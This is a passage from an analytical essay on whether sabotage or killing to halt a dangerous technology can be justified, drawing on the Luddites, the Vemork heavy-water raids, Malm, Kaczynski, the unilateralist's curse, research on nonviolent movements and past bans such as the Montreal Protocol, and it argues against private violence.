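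The value of a delay depends on the technology. For a country afraid of an enemy's first bomb, two more years without one could be very valuable. Delay matters less for the invented devices, because 1,000 are already running. Killing enough specialists to stop production for two years would leave the country with 200 fewer devices than it would otherwise have, and lower the yearly risk by about one in 5,000. A two-year halt would achieve the same reduction without killing anyone.

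To stop a technology permanently through killings alone, attackers would have to keep killing replacement scientists, who tend to be younger and to have contributed less. The 2026 campaign in Iran seems to have moved in that direction. In late March, mourners in the northern town of Asara buried Mohammad Reza Kia, whom banners described as a martyr. Salem and Shalev could find little about his work beyond a few research papers and that he had been a doctoral student in nuclear engineering until 2017.

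## Is destroying machines morally different from attacking the people who make them?

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as the Luddites attacked both machines and people. They began by breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire, where employers were cutting wages. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire, where skilled men who finished woollen cloth feared that machines would put them out of work. Their case allows a comparison between wrecking machines and killing people for the same cause. It can't settle how much force a catastrophe would justify, because the machines threatened families' livelihoods but not society's survival.

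### From frames to mill owners

The machine-breakers attacked and threatened people from early on. In January 1812 masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs entered George Ball's house near Nottingham, hit him and smashed five knitting frames, according to a reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* A month earlier, someone writing as "King Lud" had threatened to kill informers.

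In March 1812 Parliament passed *The Frame Breaking Act*, which made breaking a frame punishable by death. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one member objected that the bill might lead to men's deaths without curbing the offence. The Act also gave frame-breakers less reason to spare witnesses, since they already risked hanging. But judges seem to have relied on older laws when they sentenced Luddites to death, according to Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812*.

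On 11 April about 150 armed men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire. The defenders drove them off, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Benjamin Walker, an accomplice who became the main prosecution witness, later testified that the cloth worker George Mellor had then said the only way left was to shoot the masters, according to the history blog Luddite Bicentenary. At the end of April four men ambushed the mill owner William Horsfall on his way home from market and fatally wounded him. Mellor and two others were hanged for the murder on 8 January 1813. Eight days later the authorities hanged 14 more Luddites, most of them for the attack on Rawfolds, according to ExecutedToday's *1813* (2013).

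Horsfall's killers could not justify his death as defence. His machines threatened other people's wages, but killing him was far out of proportion to that harm. It was also unlikely to save anyone's job, because other owners could still buy the same machines.

### Machine-breaking as bargaining

In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" and thought people were wrong to see the Luddites as enemies of technology. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, and workers scattered across villages could not easily hold a strike together. If they broke an employer's machines, nobody else could do the work while they held out for better pay. Destroying other valuable property also put pressure on employers. In 1802, cloth workers in Wiltshire attacked unpopular employers' mills and burned their hay-ricks, barns and kennels.

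Hobsbawm says the Nottinghamshire attacks of 1811 and 1812 were not directed against new machinery. A Nottingham magistrate's letter from February 1812 partly supports him. The magistrate thought the frame-breakers mainly resented employers who paid less than the usual price, and reported that they once returned cloth that one of them had taken. But he added that they also broke wider frames, which made the work easier. Ball's workmen said his frames were working at full price, so bargaining doesn't explain every attack.

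An employer whose frames are at risk can save them by raising wages. Horsfall's killers gave him no such choice. If Walker told the truth, they killed him to put pressure on other owners.

Bargaining of this kind sometimes worked. Miners in Northumberland won a sizeable pay rise in the 1740s after burning pit-head machinery in riots. Hobsbawm accepts that machine-breakers could not stop industrial capitalism, but he thinks they sometimes delayed particular machines. After farm workers destroyed threshing machines in 1830, farms used far fewer of them than before. He can't tell how much of this was due to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines.

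### What can be replaced

The main argument for a moral difference is that an owner can replace a machine or be paid for it, but nobody can replace Horsfall or compensate him for his death. Compensation can therefore make it fair to take a blameless owner's machine, but not his life.

The difference also matters when attackers are wrong about a danger. If a government wrecks a factory and later learns that its products were safe, it can pay to rebuild the factory, but it can't bring back any engineers it killed.

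However, the loss of a thing matters less than the loss of a life only when people can survive without the thing. Ball, a working knitter who owned four of the five broken frames, probably needed them more than a rich merchant would have. When employers moved frames to safety, the Nottingham magistrate worried that country people would lose their means of work. Destroying a power station could kill hospital patients even if the attack itself hurt no one.

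Destroying machines is also less effective when they can be replaced. An owner who can buy another machine can restart production, so attackers may have to return. Attacks on facilities, such as the bombing of Osirak, have sometimes delayed a programme without ending it.

### The heavy-water plant and the ferry

During the Second World War, Germany controlled the Vemork heavy water plant in occupied Norway. German physicists wanted this rare form of water for a nuclear reactor, which could in principle have made plutonium for bombs. British and Norwegian officials considered bombing the plant, but sent commandos because a ground raid was less likely to hurt civilians. Walzer reports that 34 men died in the first attempt. In February 1943 a second team destroyed the equipment and escaped, and nobody was killed.

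The Germans had the plant working again within months. American aircraft bombed it that November, killing 22 Norwegian civilians, and the Germans then decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. Part of the journey was on the *Hydro*, a passenger ferry on Lake Tinn.

Members of the Norwegian resistance knew that sinking the ferry would almost certainly kill friends and neighbours, and they asked London whether the operation was worth it. London replied that destroying the cargo was very important and that it hoped this could be done "without too great misfortune", according to PBS's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005). The saboteurs sank the ferry on 20 February 1944. Of the 47 people on board, 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers died, according to *Solemn commemoration of familiar war event*, an article by Hydro, the company that owned the plant.

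To limit the deaths, the saboteurs had planned to sink the ferry where rescue would be easiest, but it left late. It sank on a Sunday, when few people travelled, and Hydro's *The Heroes of Telemark* estimates that far more would have died on a weekday.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

Many philosophers distinguish harm that a person intends from harm that she only foresees. Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with both good and bad effects can be permissible if the bad effect is neither the aim nor a means to it, and the good effect outweighs the bad one.

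One way to apply this is to ask whether a plan would have succeeded if nobody had died. If every passenger had reached the shore, the heavy water would still have been at the bottom of the lake. The saboteurs foresaw the deaths but did not need them, whereas the plan to attack Horsfall would have failed if he had recovered. Killing a weapons designer to deprive a programme of her knowledge is like killing Horsfall in this respect, even if the danger is much greater.

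The plant raid is a simpler case than the ferry because the commandos neither intended nor expected to kill civilians. Destroying a machine may therefore raise the question of double effect only when people are near it.

Walzer thinks that not intending civilian deaths is too low a standard for soldiers. He argues that they must also try to reduce the deaths they foresee, even if this puts them in some danger. The commandos at Vemork met this requirement, since a bombing raid would have moved much of the danger from soldiers to civilians.

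It is harder to say whether the saboteurs who sank the ferry met Walzer's standard. The Germans closely guarded the cargo but left the boat unwatched the night before it sailed. Attacking the cargo somewhere else might have spared the passengers, but at greater risk to the saboteurs. Walzer doesn't require soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly doom a mission, so choosing the ferry was defensible only if the alternatives were close to hopeless. With only days to plan, the saboteurs may have had good reason to think they were.

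The danger was also smaller than London feared, since Germany was not close to having a bomb. Kurt Diebner, who worked on German nuclear research, said after the war that losing Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never got a reactor running. His account is evidence that the sabotage held back the research, but not that it prevented a bomb. To the extent that officials overestimated the threat, their mistake led to the destruction of some of the plant's equipment and the deaths of the passengers.

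Philosophers also disagree about how much intentions matter. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Frances Kamm criticises the ban on intending harm and argues that even bombing people to spread terror is sometimes permissible. If she is right, an attack on makers isn't wrong simply because the attackers intend to kill them. The attackers would still have to justify killing people when destroying equipment might be enough.

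### Malm's case for sabotage

In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), climate scholar and activist Andreas Malm defends sabotage by civilians in peacetime. He argues that the climate movement should damage or destroy fossil-fuel equipment because peaceful protest has not stopped emissions from rising. He notes that yearly carbon dioxide emissions grew by about 60 percent in the 25 years after the first United Nations climate summit in 1995.

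Malm accepts that destroying someone's property against their will is violence, but thinks it is different in kind from violence against people, because nobody can be cruel to a car or make it cry. He makes an exception for things people need to live. He says that poisoning a family's groundwater or burning its last olive trees comes close to attacking the family.

Malm also thinks that people should avoid destroying property unless they have a pressing reason. He draws on William Smith, who writes about civil disobedience and sets three conditions for direct action. The targeted practice must threaten serious and irreversible harm, and milder tactics must have failed because the problem is deeply rooted. Ideally, the people responsible should also be breaking some higher law or agreement. Malm thinks fossil fuels meet all three conditions. Smith allows that a harm may be so severe or urgent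 that activists need no further justification.

In *The moral case for destroying fossil fuel infrastructure*, Malm compares the equipment to a time bomb planted in your home, which you are entitled to dismantle. The comparison is strongest where the machine does the harm. Malm points out that the windows suffragettes broke had little to do with denying women the vote, while machines that burn fossil fuels directly cause climate change. Disabling a power station stops its emissions directly, whereas breaking a window can work only by persuading somebody to act.

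The comparison is weaker in other ways. Dismantling a bomb removes the danger and deprives nobody of anything useful, whereas destroying one pipeline removes only a small part of the danger from climate change. Other pipelines may carry the same oil, and many people still depend on it for heating and transport. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni makes a related objection in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?* (2022), calling it "oddly comforting" to think that sabotage would succeed where existing movements have failed.

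A contribution to The Nation's *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* calls the moral case for sabotage unassailable but acknowledges objections to the strategy. The moral case is hard to separate from the strategy. If sabotage wouldn't reduce emissions, either directly or by changing policy, it would harm owners and users without averting any danger, and so fail the test of necessity.

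Malm is more convincing when he denies that sabotage is terrorism, which he defines roughly as killing civilians indiscriminately to spread terror. He cites the environmental philosopher Steve Vanderheiden, who considers damaging equipment a categorically distinct act, and Norwegian researchers who found 262 attacks on the oil industry among 5,000 terrorist incidents. Only 11 percent of these attacks caused casualties, and almost none did once the researchers excluded attacks on staff. This suggests that saboteurs can usually avoid killing people if they try, although a pipeline in open country is a much safer target than a staffed factory.

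### Is damaging property violence?

Some philosophers would not call Malm's sabotage violence, because a broken table, unlike a child with a broken bone, cannot feel pain or be traumatised. Others say that people can be violent towards property, but only by using vigorous, incendiary or malicious force, so the orderly demolition of an old house does not count.

In April 2026 an advocate of reducing AI risk, who opposes violence against AI companies, gave three reasons for protest movements to count property destruction as violence. First, many people already use the word that way, and if the public sees a movement as violent, arguing about definitions won't repair the damage. Second, attacks on property can escalate, since the law often allows owners to use proportionate force against people to defend it. Third, bystanders may get hurt, since it is hard to set fire to a building without putting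 somebody at risk.

The attack on Rawfolds is an example of escalation. Men who came to break machines met armed defenders, two of the attackers died, and, according to Walker, Mellor then turned to murder. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows why activists can't judge a plan only by what they intend to break.

These are good reasons for a movement to reject sabotage, or at least not to call it peaceful, but they don't make breaking a machine as bad as killing its owner. People call both a shove and a murder violent, but don't think they are equally wrong.

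### Wrecking the two factories

In the invented country, wrecking two locked and empty factories would be much easier to justify than killing the 200 specialists. But wrecking the factories would still be unnecessary if the government could close them by law. If the government refused to act, a private group would also need to show that it had the authority to act in the government's place.

Even if each attack is unlikely to hurt anyone, repeated attacks can be dangerous. Suppose a night watchman has a 5 percent chance of dying each time someone wrecks a factory, and the owners always rebuild. After ten attacks, the chance that he has died is about 40 percent. The Allies also had to attack the heavy water more than once. The successful commando raid killed nobody, but the bombing and the sinking that followed killed 36 Norwegians. Anyone who proposes to destroy a factory instead of killing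 its makers should therefore count the deaths expected from all the attacks needed to keep it closed.

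## May private people use force when governments do not act?

Suppose the parliament of the invented country hears the evidence about the devices and votes to let the factories keep running. A citizen who still expects a catastrophe may decide that it is now her job to stop production, and that if she wrecked a factory or killed a specialist, she would only be doing what the state should have done.

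Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who died in prison in 2023, reached a similar conclusion about modern technology as a whole. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, and injured 23 other people, including professors, students, a secretary and airline passengers. In 1995 he threatened to step up the killings unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto. After they printed it, his family recognised his way of arguing and contacted the police.

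### Kaczynski's argument

Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, reconstructs Kaczynski's reasoning from the manifesto and a book he published in 2016. It includes five claims of fact:

1. Technology makes people live in conditions radically different from those in which humans evolved, and takes away their control over their own lives.
2. Only a real struggle for things they need can fulfil people. Getting rich and doing science are mostly "surrogate activities", which people take up because they no longer have that struggle.
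3. Nobody can steer technology. Each invention solves some pressing problem, so people accept it, and anyone who holds back loses out to those who don't.
4. If industrial society continues, intelligent machines will wipe out humanity, or nearly everyone will live like a domestic animal, comfortable but not free.
5. A small, committed movement could bring industrial society down during a crisis, and the change would be permanent because the movement would destroy the tools and the technical books.

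The argument also needs two claims of value, which Kaczynski never states openly:

6. Harms that technology causes are very bad, while harms that nature causes hardly matter, and neither do technology's benefits.
7. Both of the futures in the fourth claim are so bad that avoiding them is worth any amount of suffering and death.

He concludes that people should destroy industrial society by any means necessary, including violence.

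Moen thinks the argument fails mainly because of the sixth claim. Kaczynski leaves out that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late 18th century, thanks to technologies such as sewers, vaccines and artificial fertiliser. He admits that people without modern technology were powerless against disease, but says they could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people today could not be just as stoical about bureaucracy and pollution. Kaczynski answers that disease is nobody's fault, whereas society imposes its own harms. That difference might matter when assigning blame, but it doesn't make death from an infection less bad for the person who dies.

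Kaczynski also gave industrial society no credit for letting people leave it. He had moved to a cabin in Montana, but he thought the freedom to live in the wild was worthless if society granted it.

Kaczynski's factual claims also have problems. He gives no argument that only two futures are possible, and elsewhere he insists that no society can predict its own development. His plan also conflicts with his third claim, because if countries that give up technology lose out to those that keep it, a revolution has to succeed everywhere at about the same time. Moen adds that, to prevent a recovery, the revolutionaries would presumably have to destroy every computer holding scientific articles and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would then have to give up the technology that had helped them win.

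Moen suspects that Kaczynski didn't need to believe the plan would work. If industrial life contains almost nothing good, people have nothing to lose by fighting it, just as prisoners in a concentration camp may reasonably attempt a hopeless escape. Anyone who values vaccines and clean water does have something to lose, so they need good evidence that violence would succeed.

The bombings would be unjustified even if all seven claims were true. Killing an advertising executive does nothing to bring down industrial society. And if competition drives technology forward whatever any individual does, as the third claim implies, individual makers are easily replaced and killing them achieves little.

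### The worries that remain

Moen thinks two of Kaczynski's worries deserve an answer. One is that people can't foresee what a technology will lead to. Nobody who watched the first printing presses could have predicted the Reformation. The other is that even people who foresee a danger may be unable to avoid it, because each group has reason to adopt a new technology before anyone can regulate it properly.

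Some people who strongly favour new technology share these worries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defends using technology to improve human abilities, has warned that an arms race in artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human psychology evolved for life in small groups armed with spears and is unfit for the power people now have.

Unlike Kaczynski, Bostrom and Savulescu recommend research on risks to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and enough international cooperation to regulate new technologies. Savulescu would add more surveillance and "moral enhancement" to make people more cooperative and less aggressive, by biological means if that becomes possible. Moen is unsure whether these proposals would work but thinks they are far more promising than terrorism. Some carry serious risks, since a government could use greater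 surveillance against its critics. But research and international agreements address the problem of competition, which would continue after an attacker killed one competitor's staff.

Moen also wants philosophers to examine the ideas behind political violence more closely, because he thinks this can sometimes discourage violence better than condemnation or threats. He assumes such violence is at least partly ideological. Prosecutors said Kaczynski's ideology was a cover for hatred, and quoted a 1971 journal entry in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and wrote that he did not expect to accomplish anything. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming 2024) finds from the archives that Kaczynski's motives were both personal and political, since the same entry describes revenge on the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for threatening freedom.

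Revenge for a political wrong is still revenge, and someone who expects to accomplish nothing by an attack can't claim that it is necessary to avert a danger. Kaczynski wrote the entry seven years before the first bomb. He may later have come to believe in his strategy, but by then he had decided that he wanted to hurt people.

### Why leave preventive force to accountable bodies?

Most people who fear a particular technology have ordinary values and do not want to abolish industry. Suppose the citizen in the invented country is one of them and has estimated the risk correctly. She still has to explain why she in particular may use force to reduce it.

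Buchanan and Keohane would require even a state to present its evidence before using force and answer to impartial reviewers afterwards. A private attacker does neither. The specialists can't challenge her evidence or appeal against her decision, and if she is wrong, she can't compensate the owners of a factory or the families of the dead.

Laws also let people know what they must do to be safe. If parliament bans the devices, a specialist who stops building them has nothing to fear from the police. But she can't be sure what would satisfy private attackers, because each may have a different standard. One might spare her if she resigned, while another might want to kill her for what she knows.

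Luban tests rules for preventive war by considering what would happen if everybody followed them, and that test is useful here too. A rule that lets people use force whenever they sincerely believe a technology threatens society would also allow force by those who sincerely believe the opposite. For example, owners who use their devices to treat a fatal disease might conclude that the campaign for a ban threatens thousands of lives, and attack the campaigners.

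Another objection is that by using a bomb, the critic would take a democratic decision away from everyone else. The country's citizens disagree about whether the devices are worth a yearly risk of one in a thousand. That is partly a question of value, and she has no more right than her neighbours to settle it. A majority may not impose just any risk on a minority, but the minority can take that complaint to a court.

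None of this rules out all private force. John Locke argued in the 17th century that people give up the right to punish when they form a political society, but may still defend themselves when the law cannot protect them in time. McMahan's hospital patient goes further by acting a week early, but she has read her enemy's plan and the police have already failed her. The citizen who fears the devices has no such evidence against any of the specialists.

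### When the state is the problem

The most serious objection to leaving force to the state is that the state may be on the makers' side. Companies may fund election campaigns or offer well-paid jobs to the officials who inspect them. The government may itself be the maker, as with most nuclear weapons. In such cases, requiring official permission to resist lets the makers veto any action against them.

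States have also done things that people were plainly entitled to resist. In November 1939 Georg Elser, a German carpenter acting alone, tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb in Munich. No German court or parliament could have stopped Hitler by then, and few philosophers would say Elser needed anyone's authority. But Hitler left before the bomb exploded, and it killed eight other people. Elser was right about the danger and about who was responsible for it, but he still needed a lesser-evil justification for risking the lives of any bystanders.

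In South Africa, the government denied most of the population the vote and in 1960 banned the African National Congress, the main organisation demanding it. At his trial in 1964, Nelson Mandela said that he and his colleagues had turned to violence only after the government had closed every peaceful route, and that they had chosen sabotage because it did not involve loss of life. They could claim to speak for millions of people who could not lawfully change the government. The armed struggle later went beyond sabotage, and a car bomb in Pretoria in 1983 killed 19 people.

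These cases show that force can be legitimate without the state's approval, but resisters may still need authority of some kind. The Norwegians who sank the *Hydro* consulted London first. Resistance movements often set up councils or governments in exile partly to make such decisions, whereas a person acting alone has nobody to consult.

A government's failure to act is also weak evidence that the makers have captured it. The hypothetical parliament may have listened to the critics and honestly decided that the devices' benefits outweigh the risk. People who lose an argument can easily believe that the winners were corrupt, so the critics need evidence beyond their own defeat, such as bribes, concealed safety tests or the arrest of people who speak out. Even then, they should try anything that might repair the institution before using force. Locke thought that people had a right to resist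 rulers who betrayed their trust, but he had in mind a long series of abuses, not one bad decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

A person considering an attack also has a reason to doubt her own judgement, even if her character and reasoning are sound. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all of them want only the common good, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one person who overestimates its value is enough.

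Suppose an attack on the factories would be wrong, and 100 well-meaning people consider it separately, each with a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that all 100 avoid the mistake is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one person makes it is about 87 percent. For *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. To reduce that chance to 5 percent among 100 people, each person's chance of being wrong would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

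The problem can be severe even in small groups. In a working version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) model each person's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. If the harm from the step equals the typical size of the errors (one standard deviation), there is about a 50 percent chance that someone in a group of only four will take it. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if the average is quite accurate.

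These calculations assume that people err independently. People who read the same websites and talk mainly to each other may all make the same mistake. If the 100 people's errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of any attack would fall from 87 percent to 2 percent. But if they did err, all 100 would be willing to attack, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. No one knows the real error rate for a decision like this. It is probably far below 2 percent for killing, though many more than 100 people may be worried about a well-known danger.

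What other informed people think is important evidence for someone who has concluded that an attack is justified. Suppose she starts by giving a 50 percent probability that it is. She and others like her each have a 50 percent chance of recognising a justified attack as justified, and a 2 percent chance of wrongly thinking an unjustified one is. Taken alone, her conclusion should make her about 96 percent confident. If she then learns that nine equally well-informed people independently reached the opposite conclusion, her confidence should fall to about 6 percent.

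She should ask them what they think rather than infer it from the fact that they haven't attacked anyone, since some may agree with her but fear prison. But if she plans the attack in secret, she may never hear their reasons. Kaczynski worked alone, and his ideas received no careful philosophical criticism until long after the bombings.

Bostrom and colleagues advise people to "comply in action, defy in thought", for example by obeying existing laws that discourage acting alone. The citizen could still believe that the devices will cause a catastrophe, and say so in public, while leaving the decision about force to a body that other people can question.

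Deference also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the philosophers concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many reforms began with people who defied majority opinion. But publishing a forbidden book or joining an illegal strike leaves opponents alive to respond, and people can often undo the effects if the rebels were wrong. The philosophers observe that the curse is worse when a step is irreversible, as killing is.

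The same reasoning counts against the makers. If 100 companies consider building a dangerous device and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, at least one will probably build it. In one of the philosophers' own examples, 19 of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations decide against cooling the planet with chemicals in the atmosphere, but the last one goes ahead. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all the makers, but a private attacker would only add another person acting on her own judgement.

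The curse can also work in reverse, when a group cannot act unless every member agrees. If a ban on the devices needed the consent of all 20 regions of the country, one region could block it by mistake. Anyone who wants citizens to leave the use of force to institutions should therefore also want those institutions to be able to act without unanimity.

### Does violence help a cause?

A private attack might still seem worthwhile if it made the public demand action. The best-known evidence on this is a 2011 book by political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which compared violent and nonviolent campaigns of the 20th century. When regimes cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times more likely than violent ones to reach their stated goals, as summarized in Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021), *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party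 support*. Other researchers also found that nonviolent movements succeeded more often, and one linked violent opposition to conflict after a change of regime and a lower chance of lasting democracy.

That doesn't prove that choosing nonviolence caused the difference. Movements may turn to violence because their situation is already desperate, in which case they might have failed either way. Researchers must also decide how to classify a campaign in which most people march peacefully and a few riot. Martin, in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, thinks that one critic of the field idealises science, but agrees that it is worth recognising how values affect both the research and the criticisms of it.

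Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide which participants read about violence. Orazani and colleagues combined 16 results, mostly from experiments, that measured how willing 4,598 outsiders were to support a movement. Support was 0.25 standard deviations higher for nonviolent movements than for violent ones, a small to moderate effect. About 57 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read about a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had read about a violent one.

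Some of the studies also had a comparison group that read about neither tactic. Reading about nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations relative to that group, though a difference that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. Reading about violence lowered it by 0.03, which is practically nothing. The experiments therefore give some reason to think that peaceful tactics increase support, but they don't show that violence reduces it.

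Even this modest estimate of nonviolence's advantage may be too high. Orazani and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that results showing no difference were less likely to be published. They also note that earlier estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.43. Participants who read a short description of a movement experience none of the fear or disruption that real violence causes. That fear might turn people against the cause or make their government give in.

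Outsiders may also be more forgiving when a movement has tried peaceful means first. In later experiments, reported in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, Orazani, Wohl and Leidner presented participants with invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom. People were more willing to support violence if the movement had turned to it after nonviolence failed. This may help explain sympathy for the African National Congress, but the finding concerns only what observers will tolerate, which may include violence that achieves nothing.

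These findings are hard to apply to attacks on the makers of a technology. Most of the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, and they could succeed when large numbers of people stopped obeying. *Pillars of Protest*, a report from the Norwegian development agency Norad, finds that mass movements do better when they are nonviolent, large and drawn from many parts of society, although their success rate has begun to fall. An attack on one person's home, such as the April 2026 attack on the home of the AI executive Sam Altman, is not a mass movement, so the sixfold difference can't be used to predict its effect.

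Critics of the devices also have nonviolent options beyond voting and petitions. Orazani and colleagues count peacefully occupying government buildings and blocking roads as nonviolent, because the protesters don't mean to injure opponents or damage their property. These tactics may be illegal, and blocking a road can endanger someone in an ambulance, but they leave the makers alive and able to change their minds. That matters in the invented country, where the 200 specialists could stop production by refusing to work. Critics who threaten to kill the specialists will find it much harder to persuade them to stop work.

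## If production stops, may existing instances be kept?

If the 200 specialists in the invented country stopped work tomorrow, 1,000 devices would still be running. The government could let the owners keep them, take them all away, or spare some and destroy the rest. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that spared some of its machines, destroyed the rest and fought a civil war over it.

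### Erewhon and the mangle

In the novel *Erewhon*, a professor writes a book arguing that machines will evolve until they replace humanity. His readers destroy every machine introduced in the last 271 years and forbid all new inventions. The law treats anyone who breaks the ban as having typhus, which Erewhonians regard as one of the worst crimes.

Butler's professor admits that even the advanced machines of his day are harmless. He fears how fast machines are changing, and wants the advanced ones destroyed because he expects more dangerous ones to descend from them. He is treating existing instances as part of the means of production. On that view, halting production is not enough, since the next inventor could start from whatever machines remained.

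He can't ask for every machine to be destroyed, though. *Death by Mangle* (Gillott, 2011) points out that he concedes people depend on machines so heavily that losing all of them would wipe out humanity within six weeks. In Butler's account, he would like to destroy the last 500 years of inventions but offers to settle for 300. After arguing for several years about a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, the two sides agree on 271 years, which is just long enough for the mangle to be destroyed too.

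A cut-off date is easy to apply, but machines on either side of it may be equally dangerous. It also determines who bears the burden. Gillott notes that poor people in Victorian England who had a mangle could earn a living by taking in washing, and so stay out of the workhouse. Losing the mangle would have hurt them much more than a household that sent its washing out.

The war that followed reportedly halved the population, making it as bad as many of the disasters a ban might be meant to prevent. Butler adds that the enemies of machinery invented new weapons to win. Afterwards they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every book on mechanics, but they failed to destroy the knowledge. About 300 years later, scholars collected the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done. By then the ban held because nobody sane wanted the forbidden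 inventions back.

### Stocks that shrink and stocks that grow

Suppose the hypothetical devices are a hundred times more dangerous than before, so that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Production has stopped, and owners retire 5 percent of the remaining devices each year. With 1,000 devices in the first year, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. In the second year, 950 devices remain and the expected number falls to 0.095. The expected total over all years is 0.1 ÷ 0.05, or 2.

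An expected number is an average. If many countries were in this position, some would be lucky and have no catastrophe, while others would have three or four. The chance of at least one is about 86 percent. (The sum assumes that the country and its other devices carry on after a catastrophe, which may not be true.)

A device lasts 20 years on average, so every 100 more that the factories make add 100 × 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2, expected catastrophes. Ten more years of production would add as much danger as the entire existing stock. If production never stopped, the stock would rise towards 2,000 devices, which would cause 0.2 expected catastrophes every year.

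This makes a halt urgent. Each year's delay in stopping production adds 0.2 expected catastrophes if the owners keep the new devices, while each year's delay in removing the old ones adds 0.1 at first and less later. But the two catastrophes expected from the existing stock are still far too many to accept for a useful device. At the original risk of one in a million, the stock's total would be 0.02, and ten years of production would still add as much risk as the whole stock. Comparing the two therefore can't settle whether owners may keep their devices. The government also has to consider how large the remaining danger is and what removal would cost.

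Removing existing devices may reduce risk less than intended. If owners surrender 800 devices and hide 200, the expected number of catastrophes falls from 2 to 0.4, provided that the hidden devices are no riskier than before. If they become five times riskier because no one inspects them, the expected number returns to 2.

The case for tolerating existing devices depends on their wearing out. If they never did, they would cause 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, or 10 in a century, and the total would keep rising. A government could then delay removing them but would eventually have to do it.

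The problem is worse if the devices copy themselves. At a rate of 4 percent a year, the stock shrinks by only 1 percent a year and the total rises from 2 to 10. At 10 percent, the stock grows by 5 percent a year, and 1,000 devices become about 11,500 in 50 years. Closing the factories then does little good, since the devices keep multiplying without them.

Somebody might also learn how to build more from a single device. If anyone who takes one apart can set up a secret factory, removing 999 of the 1,000 devices leaves most of that danger, and every year in which the factory makes 100 devices adds another 0.2. This is the Erewhonian professor's reason for destroying harmless machines. It doesn't support killing the specialists, because they are easier to replace if a stranger can learn their skills from a device.

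The model includes only dangers to people, so it omits any wrong done to the instances themselves, which matters if they are living or sentient.

### What real bans did with the stock

Governments have dealt with existing instances in very different ways:

| Ban | New instances | Existing instances |
|---|---|---|
| American machine-gun law, 1986 | Private buyers may not have them | Owners kept registered guns and may sell them |
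| Australian gun law, 1996 | Most people may not buy the banned types | The government bought and destroyed them |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Members phased out production | Most equipment stayed in use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Members may not make them | Members had to destroy stocks and close plants |
| Smallpox virus | Vaccination ended natural spread | Two laboratories keep samples |
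| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | All but five members promise not to acquire them | Five states keep theirs |

In May 1986 the United States Congress banned civilians from acquiring machine guns that were not already lawfully registered. Owners could keep registered guns and sell them with federal approval. Fewer than 200,000 such guns exist, and criminals very rarely use them. The larger problem is new, illegal production of small parts that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. Federal agents recovered 814 of these parts between 2012 and 2016, and 5,454 in the next five years.

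Tolerating the existing guns was fairly safe because there were few of them and the government had required registration since 1934. But guns last a long time if owners look after them, so the number shrinks slowly. The ban also made the owners richer. A rifle that cost around $1,000 in 1986 can now sell for more than $30,000.

Australia chose to remove existing weapons after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. Its governments banned most people from owning semi-automatic rifles and some types of shotgun, then bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns, funded by a one-year rise in an income levy. Several states had never registered rifles, so nobody could have counted the guns if owners had been allowed to keep them.

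Gun deaths fell afterwards, but they had already been falling, and researchers still disagree about how much the buyback contributed. Australians now own more guns than they did before 1996, though mostly of types the law still allows. A buyback permanently lowers the number of instances only if people can't replace what they hand in with something equally dangerous.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with gases that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Rich countries stopped nearly all production of CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010, but people kept their refrigerators and left the foam in their walls. The ozone layer is recovering, and over most of the world it should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Stopping production has therefore worked well without a general removal of existing products.

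Letting owners keep existing CFCs still did harm, because old equipment and foam leak. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that destroying the remaining CFCs could bring forward the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. The leaks also made illegal production harder to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, and they had to work out whether old foam was leaking faster or somebody was making the gas illegally. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China. If owners had kept no CFCs, any emissions would have been clear evidence of new production.

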